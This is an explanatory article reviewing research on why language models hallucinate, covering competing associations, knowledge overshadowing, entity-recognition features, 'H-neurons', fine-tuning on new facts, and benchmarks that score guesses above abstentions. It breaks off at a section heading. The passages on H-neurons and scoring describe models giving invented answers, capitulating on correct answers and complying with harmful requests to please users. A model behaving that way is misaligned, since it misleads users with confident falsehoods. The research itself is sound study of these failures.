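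One of their prompts describes a successful singer born in New York and ends with "He is El". The correct continuation is "Elvis Crespo", but the fully open model OLMo-7B tended towards "Elton John". Adding a sentence saying that the singer never watched *The Lion King* made "Elton John" even more likely. Elton John wrote songs for that film, and his association with it outweighed the word "never".

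Sun and colleagues also explain why common associations would come to dominate. They show that, in a simplified model of attention, the training signal for an association can be no larger than the trigger's frequency multiplied by the gap between the model's predictions and the data. A rare trigger therefore produces little correction even when the model's prediction is badly wrong.

Sun and colleagues' tracing method searches for a trigger that produces the same false answer in other contexts. It first creates 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones, and records which variants still lead to the false answer. It then builds the trigger one token at a time, keeping the 20 candidates most strongly associated with the false answer at each step. To test the trigger, the researchers placed it in new text, either random tokens or filler written by other language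 models.

Triggers half as long as the original prompt reproduced the same false answer 46.5% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over seven kinds of question, compared with 19.8% for the best standard attribution method. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%.

The method also helps explain false references. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o a link to a preprint from October 2014 and asked for a summary. It summarised a different, much-cited paper, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization". Using the method, they identified fragments of the link as the trigger. GPT-4o named "Adam" again when similar fragments followed a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon or appeared among random words in several languages.

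OLMo's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues could check whether the model's associations came from it. For each trigger, they calculated the share of documents containing it that also contained the false answer. This share correlated strongly (0.72) with how often the trigger brought back the model's false answer.

These experiments are good evidence about the source of the wrong answer, but they don't establish that the model had stored the right one. The theory covers cases where it had and cases where it hadn't. When both answers have associations near zero, the choice between them is close to random, and Sun and colleagues include facts that appear only once in the training text in this category. If a model gives August 12 as Elin Marwick's birthday, a trace might show which words in the prompt favour August, but it would look much the same whether the correct date, March 14,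 had a weaker association or none at all.

### Knowledge overshadowing

To tell whether a model's false answer comes from competing facts or a missing fact, researchers can train the model on text that contains both of the competing facts. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where one condition in a question suppresses another. For example, when a Qwen chatbot was asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, it answered with Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, because "machine learning" had overshadowed "African".

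In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on artificial statements, all of them true by construction. The statements came in pairs of patterns that shared most of their tokens. "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day" illustrate the design. "Happy" is common to both, and the second word decides the third. If the first pattern is much more frequent, a model may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year", although it never saw that phrase in training. The relative hallucination rate *R* measures this:

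*R* = p(Year, given "Happy Groundhog") / p(Year, given "Happy New")

Zhang and colleagues varied three quantities:

- *P* is the number of training examples of the common pattern divided by the number of the rare one. It ranged from 2 to 100.
- *L* is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare pattern. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" rules out the politician Kim Jong Un, so *L* is 7.
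- *S* is the number of parameters in the model, from 160 million to 13 billion.

*R* rose linearly with the logarithm of each quantity. For *P*, the law is *R* = α log(*P*/*P*₀), where α and *P*₀ are constants fitted to the data, and the laws for *L* and *S* have the same form. Raising *P* from 5 to 10 therefore adds as much to *R* as raising it from 50 to 100. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary English, the laws predicted the hallucination rates with an average relative error of 8%.

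The effect of *L* also appears in a much larger model. GPT-4o gave a 0% chance that a dead cat put in Schrödinger's box would be alive when the box was opened. When the dead cat was one item in a longer description of the box, the model said 50%, which is the answer to the famous version of the puzzle.

This is stronger evidence for competition than a trace of a wrong answer, because the training text did contain the rare pattern. The result for model size needs more caution, because the models came from several families and differed in more than size. A larger model may also store more rare facts from ordinary text, which could offset its greater tendency to overshadow them. The law also cannot hold at every scale, because its formula rises without limit and a probability cannot exceed 1.

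Zhang and colleagues also tried to recover the suppressed answers without retraining. They hid the overshadowed word, observed which answers the model then favoured, and subtracted the log-probabilities of those answers from the original ones. The difference is the hidden word's contribution. They tested this on proverbs with altered endings. In a typical item, the model must give a proverb that begins "Actions speak louder than" and ends in "Thoughts", where the usual ending is "words". The method raised Llama-2's accuracy from 28.8% to 41.9%. The model therefore had the information it needed in these cases, but that information came from the prompt, so the test provides little evidence about facts that the model must recall from its parameters.

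### Inference misalignment and TrapQA

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what they call inference misalignment, in which a model can state the relevant facts separately but fails to use them together. In their example, a model must choose whether Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi was the physicist and university teacher who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate the theory of special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but special relativity is so strongly associated with Einstein that a model may choose him despite the words "did not".

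They describe a model's inference as a choice between paths. A path consists of a key *k*, which is a cue in the prompt, and a task *t*, which is the relation the cue calls up. The prior π(*k*, *t*) is the path's relative frequency in the training text. For a prompt *z*, the shortcut path (*k*ₛ, *t*ₛ) leads to the wrong answer *y*ₛ, and the path (*k*\*, *t*\*) leads to the right answer *y*\*. Their theorem gives the approximate lower bound:

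P(*y*ₛ | *z*) / P(*y*\* | *z*) ≳ [π(*k*ₛ, *t*ₛ) / π(*k*\*, *t*\*)] × [P(*y*ₛ | *z*; *k*ₛ, *t*ₛ) / P(*y*\* | *z*; *k*\*, *t*\*)] ≳ 1

The first bracket is the prior ratio. The second compares how strongly each path predicts its own answer. If the training text contains the Einstein path 50 times as often as the Fermi path and both predict their answers equally strongly, the model favours Einstein by about 50 to 1.

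Hu and colleagues tested the idea with TrapQA, a set of questions in two parts. For the first part, they removed the names from scientists' Wikipedia profiles and selected pairs with very similar profiles. For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a description that fits both scientists, followed by a fact that rules one of them out. This produced 2,925 questions. In the main version, the model being tested receives only the two names and the description, and in a control version it also receives both profiles. Two further questions test separately whether the model can apply the decisive fact to each scientist.

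| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, with profiles | Errors when both checks were right | Share of names-only errors with both checks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
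| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 53.0% |

The last column is the main evidence that facts can be available but unused. Between 36% and 80% of the errors came from models that had answered both checks correctly. These figures probably overstate what the models had stored, because each check is a true-or-false question and a model that guessed would get both right a quarter of the time. Gemini's low error rates are hard to compare with those of the other models, since Gemini helped to write the questions.

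The second part of TrapQA has 500 questions about everyday choices, similar to whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. DeepSeek, without reasoning, chose wrongly in 36.4% of cases, Claude in 16.2%, GPT-5.2 in 8.8% and Gemini in 3.6%. The prompt supplies the decisive information here, so these errors are failures of reasoning rather than false answers from memory.

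### Whether the prompt can shift the odds

The theorem depends on an assumption that seems unlikely for many prompts. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two keys after the model has processed the prompt are:

P(*k*ₛ | *z*) / P(*k*\* | *z*) = [π(*k*ₛ) / π(*k*\*)] × [P(*z* | *k*ₛ) / P(*z* | *k*\*)]

The last bracket is the evidence from the prompt. Hu and colleagues assume that it equals one, and make a similar assumption about the tasks. This means that once the prompt has brought up the two candidates, nothing else in it changes the odds between them. But the prompt contains a fact that rules one candidate out. If the prior odds favour Einstein by 50 to 1, and the wording is 200 times as likely under the Fermi path, the odds become 4 to 1 for Fermi and the model gets the question right.

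Without this evidence, the conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions. Hu and colleagues define the shortcut as the path with the higher training frequency and assume its confidence is at least as high as that of the correct path. The proof also drops a ratio of two normalising terms. This ratio can be well below one, which could reverse the result.

Hu and colleagues defend the assumption for keys that rarely occur together in the training text, because the model has had little chance to learn how one should affect the other. They also give a weaker version, in which the prompt can raise or lower the weight of any path by a factor of up to *B*. The shortcut is then certain to dominate only if its prior advantage exceeds *B*². If *B* is 10, for example, the shortcut must be more than 100 times as frequent. They couldn't measure *B* or the prior advantage, because the training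 text of the models they tested isn't available.

Their own results suggest that prompts often do change how likely each answer is. Adding the profiles cut Claude's error rate with low thinking from 23.9% to 0.2%, although the candidates and the model's training were the same. Longer reasoning also reduced errors substantially for Claude and DeepSeek, and it too works by adding text that the model can continue from.

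Fame, the most obvious measure of prior frequency, also fails to predict the errors. Hu and colleagues estimated each scientist's fame from the page views, length and links of their Wikipedia article. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of questions, but all eight configurations made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 with high thinking, for example, got 8.2% of them wrong, compared with 13.5% of the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts are associations with particular awards, institutions or fields rather than with famous names. That is plausible, but they did not count those associations. A direct test could count both associations in the training text of a fully open model such as OLMo and vary the strength of the evidence in the prompt.

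The theorem is best read as describing an extreme case in which the prompt does not influence the choice. The finding that models make errors about facts they can state separately does not depend on the theorem.

### The reversal curse

A model can also fail to retrieve a stored fact because of the order in which it learned the fact's parts. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2024) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A".

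Suppose the only page about Elin Marwick's work says, "Elin Marwick made the green bowl in the village chapel." Because her name comes first, pretraining on this sentence strengthens the link from her name to the bowl but does not train the model to predict her name from a description of the bowl. The model may answer correctly when asked what Marwick made, but may name a better-known potter when asked who made the green bowl in the village chapel.

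Sun and colleagues explain the reversal curse by saying that learned associations run in one direction. The lookup table that Meng and colleagues proposed suggests how this could work inside the network. The table's key is the subject's name, and its value is a set of properties. A matrix that maps the name to the bowl does not necessarily map the bowl to the name. In the reversed question, the bowl is the subject, and the table may have no entry for it.

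Whether a fact counts as stored therefore depends partly on the question asked. The reversal curse especially affects facts that appear only once in the training text, because a single sentence usually presents a fact in only one order. A model could retain Marwick's page perfectly and still give false answers to half the questions the page could settle.

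## The view that an internal check on what the model knows misfires

When a model lacks a fact, or a stronger association overrides a fact it has stored, it can abstain instead of making a false statement. Some part of the computation must therefore determine whether it answers. On this view, whether the model answers depends on an internal signal of whether it recognises the person or thing in the question. If the signal is wrong or too weak, the model answers a question it should have declined.

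To test this, researchers first have to find the signal among the thousands of activations that a model computes at every token.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Single neurons are often hard to interpret. A network seems to represent more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping patterns, a hypothesis that Naseem describes under its usual name, superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that pulls these patterns apart. Researchers run the language model on a large body of text without changing it, save the activations *x* from one layer, and train the autoencoder to rebuild them in two steps:

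1. The encoder turns *x* into a much longer list of strengths, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero.
2. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by its own fixed direction *d*ⱼ and adds up the results. With a constant *b*, the reconstruction is *x̂* = *b* + Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*d*ⱼ.

Training minimises this loss:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of strengths above zero)

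The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises the use of many directions at once. Each direction is a feature, and the list of features can be very long. *From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) expanded the 768 activations of an image model into 49,152 features.

The training does not specify what a feature means, so researchers infer its meaning afterwards from the texts that activate it. A label such as "unknown-entity feature" is therefore an interpretation. The reconstruction is imperfect, and whatever it leaves out has no label.

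Researchers can also use features in experiments. In steering, they add a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs, so that *x* becomes *x* + α*d*ⱼ, and observe how the output changes.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a recognition signal in the open-weight models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the models complete statements about their attributes, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got none right, and discarded the rest.

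At the last token of each name, they gave every feature a score:

separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

For the known-entity feature, the researchers chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four categories. They chose the unknown-entity feature the same way, but reversed the subtraction in the score. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, "Michael Jordan" activates the known-entity feature, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activates the unknown-entity feature. The film title *12 Angry Men* and the altered title "20 Angry Men" show the same contrast.

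As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

| Share of new song titles that activate the feature | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction, but in both Gemma models the unknown-entity feature stays inactive on almost half of the titles. If abstention depends on this feature, the models will not abstain on many unfamiliar names. The inactivity may be correct for some titles, because a new song can share its title with an old one, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the titles may overlap with the training text.

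### Steering a model into refusal or invention

The Gemma autoencoders were trained on base models, which had not been taught when to abstain. Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether the same features affect the chat versions, whose post-training included examples of refusal. They put 100 questions about unknown names to Gemma 2 2B and used the features to steer it at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction.

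Adding the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost every question in all four categories. In another test, the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in this feature's direction, and refusals fell sharply. The second result is more informative because it suggests that the model relies on this direction when it refuses without steering.

The evidence for the opposite effect is weaker. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. But this effect matters most for false answers, because a model can invent an answer only if it doesn't refuse.

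Both features also influence recall. Ferrando and colleagues found that the attention heads that extract a subject's properties attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced attention to the name significantly more than nine of ten random features did in Gemma 2 2B, and more than all ten did in Llama. In Gemma 2 9B, it had a larger effect than only one of the ten, although the second-best unknown-entity feature had a larger effect than nine. A misfiring check could therefore cause errors either by letting the model answer when it lacks the fact or by weakening its retrieval of a fact it has stored.

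### Three basketball players

Three names from these experiments show what the check does in Gemma 2 2B when it works and when it fails.

LeBron James's name activates the known-entity feature. For well-known players, the attention heads that extract attributes promote relevant words. One head, for example, promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors" for Kawhi Leonard, two of his teams.

Wilson Brown is a made-up player, and his name activates the unknown-entity feature. The chat model declines to answer a question about him. When Ferrando and colleagues added the known-entity feature, the model invented an answer.

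The model got every attribute of the player Leo Barnhorst wrong. When asked where he was born, the unmodified chat model output "Berlin, Germany". Adding a little of the unknown-entity feature (α = 100) shortened the answer to "Germany". Adding more (α = 200) produced a response that the model did not have access to such information.

The model could therefore decline the question about Barnhorst, but the steering does not show why it failed to do so without intervention. The feature may have been inactive on his name, or active but too weak. A direct test would compare the feature's activity in unmodified runs where the model invented an answer and in those where it refused.

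### Attribution graphs and refusal by default

Steering shows that a feature can change an answer, but not which other features it works through. An attribution graph maps those intermediate features for a single prompt. To build one, researchers train sparse components to imitate the model's MLPs, then swap them in for the MLPs to create a replacement model. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features they activate and the possible next tokens. An edge from one feature to another shows how much the first directly raised or lowered the second's activation on that prompt.

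The replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly. The graph includes the differences as error nodes, which have no interpretation. The graph also uses fixed attention patterns from the original run, so it does not show why the model attended to one word rather than another.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model. The paper describes a "can't answer" path that is active by default. Features for known entities suppress this path, which allows the model to answer. If a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested detail, these features can still suppress the path and lead the model to give a false answer.

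Elin Marwick would be such a case if hundreds of pages discussed her bowls and only one gave her birthday. Her name would suppress the default refusal, and the model would write a date even if it had not learned the right one.

This account explains errors about familiar people better than Ferrando and colleagues' steering experiments do, because it specifies how recognition prevents a refusal. But the published graphs cover selected prompts, so they can show that a false answer arose this way, but not what share of false answers do.

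### Whether a familiar name means a known fact

Recognising a name is different from knowing a particular fact about the person or thing it refers to. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, asked about each player's birthplace, birth date and teams, and labelled a player as known if the model got at least two answers right. The model could therefore have got the birth date wrong for every player labelled as known.

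On the view that the check misfires, this gap partly explains the model's false answers, since they would get through there. But the gap also weakens the claim that the features represent what the model knows. Ferrando and colleagues call the features a possible form of self-knowledge, and add that other forms may not exist. They also concede that some labels will be wrong, because a model may guess some attributes correctly or fail to recall the few they tested. In a separate experiment on chat models, they found features whose activity, measured after the model had read the whole question, differed between right and wrong answers. Those features are closer to what researchers look for when they train probes for truth.

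Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the known-entity and unknown-entity features do not just track how predictable the words in a name are. They compared the features' activity on ordinary web text with the probability that the model had given each token. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity feature and about zero for the unknown-entity feature.

The conclusion is convincing for the unknown-entity feature. For the known-entity feature, the correlation is low partly because the feature is active on only 0.6% of tokens. If we treat the feature as simply on or off, a correlation of 0.067 means that the tokens that activate it are, on average, nearly 0.9 standard deviations more probable than the others. Predictability may therefore explain a good part of what this feature responds to.

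Another objection is that steering may push the model into a state it would never reach by itself. In the refusal experiments, the added vector was about twice as long as the layer's normal activations. With even longer vectors, the answers about Barnhorst became incoherent. At one setting, the model told the user to associate him with baseball.

Several results suggest that the size of the vector probably doesn't explain everything. As a control, Ferrando and colleagues steered with random features at the same strength. In the attention experiments on Gemma, the vector was about half the normal length or less, and the model began to decline the question about Barnhorst when the vector was no longer than normal activations. Removing the direction from the weights doesn't add a large vector. The objection is stronger against the invented answer about Wilson Brown, which appeared only after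 the known-entity feature was added.

### Features in disordered text

Suresh and colleagues found that shuffling the words of ordinary texts made Pythia-160M, a small language model, activate more features. The difference was largest at layer 9, where the shuffled texts activated an average of 81 more features than the originals. Shuffling longer runs of words had a smaller effect. An image model showed the same pattern when they shuffled patches of its pictures. Abstention would be easier if networks activated few features when their input made no sense.

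They interpret this as the model imposing familiar concepts on input that lacks them. If so, unfamiliar input leaves no gap that the model could easily recognise as missing knowledge, and a separate check would have more to suppress. But the autoencoders were trained on ordinary text, so they may need more features to reconstruct unusual activations. The result also may not apply to a well-formed question about an obscure potter, which is much less disordered than a shuffled page.

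Suresh and colleagues then tested whether features predict hallucinations. Gemma 2B-IT, an instruction-tuned model, summarised 1,006 articles, and another model scored each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1 (hallucinated). A linear model used the features that each article activated at layer 11 to predict whether its summary would score above or below the median, and was right 73% of the time. It explained about 27% of the variation in the scores.

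Switching off the ten features most strongly linked to hallucination, out of 16,384, reduced the average hallucination score of the worst quarter of summaries from 0.91 to 0.72. Part of the drop could be chance if the model generated the summaries by random sampling, because the worst summaries in any batch tend to improve on a second attempt. The test also concerns input hallucinations, where the right answer is in the prompt, so it is only indirect evidence about false answers from memory.

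The paper calls the suppression "a primitive mechanism" and leaves open whether the findings apply to the largest models. The experiments support this modest description. Mila, the institute where most of the team works, makes a stronger claim in its summary, *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, which has a section headed "Ready for deployment".

### Neurons linked to false answers

A false answer might also come from a general push towards answering, whatever the name. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for one in single MLP neurons instead of features. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without abstaining. For each neuron *j*, they measured its contribution to the MLP's output at the tokens of the answer:

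contribution = ‖output of neuron *j* alone‖ / ‖output of the whole MLP‖

They then trained a classifier to predict from these contributions whether an answer was false. A penalty on the classifier's weights set most of them to zero. The neurons with positive weights, which were more active in false answers, are the H-neurons. The table compares classifiers that used H-neurons with classifiers that used equally many random neurons. On the trivia test, half of the answers were false, so guessing would score 50%.

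| Model | H-neurons per thousand | Trivia: H-neurons / random | Invented names: H-neurons / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 78.4% / 61.7% | 91.1% / 80.9% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.01 | 81.0% / 61.1% | 86.6% / 57.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.10 | 76.9% / 62.0% | 71.9% / 56.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.18 | 83.6% / 65.2% | 95.9% / 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 70.1% / 56.1% | 43.1% / 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.01 | 82.7% / 68.4% | 96.7% / 69.6% |

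Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 such neurons, so its share is about 35. The exception in the table is Llama 3.1 8B, whose H-neurons did worse than random ones on questions about invented names. The random neurons also did better than chance on trivia in every model, which suggests that information about errors is spread widely across the network.

Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading text in the prompt, give up a right answer when challenged, and comply with harmful requests. The average slope of this increase was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that H-neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at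 the expense of the truth.

None of these four tests measures false answers to ordinary factual questions. Following misleading text in a prompt can be the right behaviour if the user wants an answer based on that text. The effects were also uneven. As the scaling factor increased, Gemma 3 4B first became more likely to give up right answers, then less likely. Gao and colleagues accept that strong scaling may push activations outside their normal range, and say that simply suppressing the neurons is not enough to control hallucination.

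They trace the neurons' origin to pretraining. Classifiers trained on the instruction-tuned models also separated true from false answers in the corresponding base models, and instruction tuning generally changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. This agrees with Ferrando and colleagues' finding that features from a base model affect refusals in the chat version. The classifier and weight results do not show that the neurons already caused compliance in the base models, because the scaling experiments used the tuned models.

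### A replication from 2026

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. They used three sets of questions: general trivia, biomedicine and web searches. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen false answer above a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is chance. In Gemma, the AUROC was 0.81 for trivia, 0.97 for biomedicine and 0.63 for web searches. MedGemma scored slightly lower on all three.

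The detection result therefore replicated. However, Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect, whereas Gao and colleagues had excluded them, so some of the "hallucinations" that the replication's classifiers detected may have been refusals.

The evidence that particular neurons are responsible was weaker. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across the three sets of questions, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons that the method had not selected. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, the penalty tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily. Resampling the training data changed the selection considerably, and no neuron was selected for all three sets. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the method finds a real signal, but that the selected neurons are only samples from a larger correlated group.

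They also switched the neurons off and, separately, doubled their activity. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

| | Gemma 3 4B, trivia | MedGemma 4B, biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| H-neurons switched off | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| H-neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Control with random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the H-neurons have a causal effect, because switching them off lowered accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount. That is hard to accept for MedGemma, where switching off random neurons as a control changed accuracy by 1.8 points and switching off H-neurons changed it by only 0.9. In Gemma, the H-neurons had the larger effect, 2.4 points compared with 1.4 for random neurons.

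Lower accuracy also does not show whether the models made more false statements, because this scoring counts an abstention as a wrong answer. Switching off neurons that promote compliance should make a model abstain more often. To test the neurons' role in hallucination, the experiment would have to count abstentions and false answers separately.

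## The view that later training and scoring teach models to guess

Most of the popular tests of language models give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring causes hallucination to persist after pretraining. Developers compare versions of a model by their test scores, and a version that guesses when uncertain will outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know."

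### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for an abstention, and deducts *L* points for a wrong answer. If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is:

expected score = *p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is better when *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > 0. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, and therefore:

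*p* > *t*, where *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

The table shows this threshold for four penalties, with the expected scores for an answer that is 80% likely to be right and for a birthday guessed at random.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Expected score, 80% likely | Expected score, random birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.20 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.00 | −8.97 |

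The top row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading, where even a random date scores better on average than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that such grading always favors guessing, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the answers. If there is a finite number of possible answers and one is right, at least one must have a probability above zero, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

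A test can create the same incentives without deducting points by giving one point for a right answer, *t* points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer. Giving three quarters of a point for an abstention, for example, is equivalent to deducting 3 points for a wrong answer.

### What popular benchmarks reward

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests. The other two each rank models on a single test. SWE-bench uses software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam uses very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten tests these leaderboards use give essentially no credit for "I don't know".

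The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. The grading instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that has problems such as hallucinations. A model that honestly declines to answer could therefore score lower than one that invents an answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but a well-calibrated model can still give many false answers.

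Some newer tests penalise errors. The net score that Anthropic reports for AA-Omniscience, for example, is equivalent to deducting one point for each wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding such tests will be enough while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. They propose changing the main tests instead.

### Stating the penalty in the question

They propose open rubrics, in which each question states how the test will score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A model could then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

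To see how the choice of score affects a developer's decisions, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method for reducing false answers. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the method returns the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Guesses tend to vary from run to run, so this check catches many of them, but it misses any false answer that the model repeats.

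They ran four models from different companies on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each cell of the table gives the score without the check, then with it.

| | Accuracy, ordinary question | Penalty of 1, ordinary question | Penalty of 1, stated in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
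| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, that share fell from 44% to 14%, so the check removed 7 right answers and about 30 wrong ones per 100 questions. Accuracy reflects only the lost right answers, so a developer who judged the check by accuracy would reject it for all four models.

When the question included the rule, the check improved every model's score at all four penalties. But with no penalty, the prompt told the model never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with one that picked the better of the two answers. The small gain in that case (from 0.50 to 0.51 for GPT-5) comes from the second attempt.

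The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Stating the rule also reversed the ranking of o4-mini and the more cautious GPT-5-mini. On ordinary questions, o4-mini was again slightly more accurate, at 20.6% to 16.0%. When the prompt told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini led by 21.8% to 20.2%. It attempted about 62 more questions per 100, getting roughly 6 right and 56 wrong. Without this instruction, GPT-5-mini had evidently been answering the questions it was more likely to get right, since it was correct on about 43% of those and on only about 9% of the rest.

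The case study shows which method a score favours, but it involved no training, so it doesn't show that scoring caused the models' behaviour. The table gives some reason to doubt that it did. On ordinary questions without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained about 33% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro about 1%, although their developers compete on much the same leaderboards. If the leaderboards do push models towards guessing, some developers can resist that pressure much more than others. Supporting the causal claim requires experiments that change a model's training and measure the effect.

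### Fine-tuning on facts new to the model

Supervised fine-tuning, an early step in post-training, uses example dialogues that can contain facts the base model never learned. If an example gives Elin Marwick's birthday and the base model never learned it, the training may teach the model to write a date whether or not it has learned the correct one.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a closed base model from Google. They first sorted questions by how well the model already knew the answers. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking one greedy answer and 16 random samples per set. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, and as highly known if all ten greedy answers were right.

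They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had learned all of them and its accuracy on the test questions had dropped. A linear formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

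accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all examples)

The formula predicts about 44% accuracy for a model that has learned a training set of only known facts, and about 29% for one that has learned only unknown facts. Much of the lost accuracy was on facts the model had reliably answered correctly before. When every training example was unknown, accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

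Accuracy also fell on types of question that the training set didn't include. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general behaviour of giving answers that aren't based on information from its earlier training.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the answers to unknown questions, which made up half of the training set, with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the ordinary version of the model answered every test question and got 43% right and 57% wrong. The relabelled version answered 58.7% of the questions and was right on 61.8% of those, or about 36% right and 22% wrong over all questions. Relabelling removed about 35 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. It also seemed to prevent the loss of accuracy from long training. After 50 passes, the relabelled model was still right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, while the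 ordinary model's accuracy had fallen to 38.8%.

### Learned guessing or damaged memory

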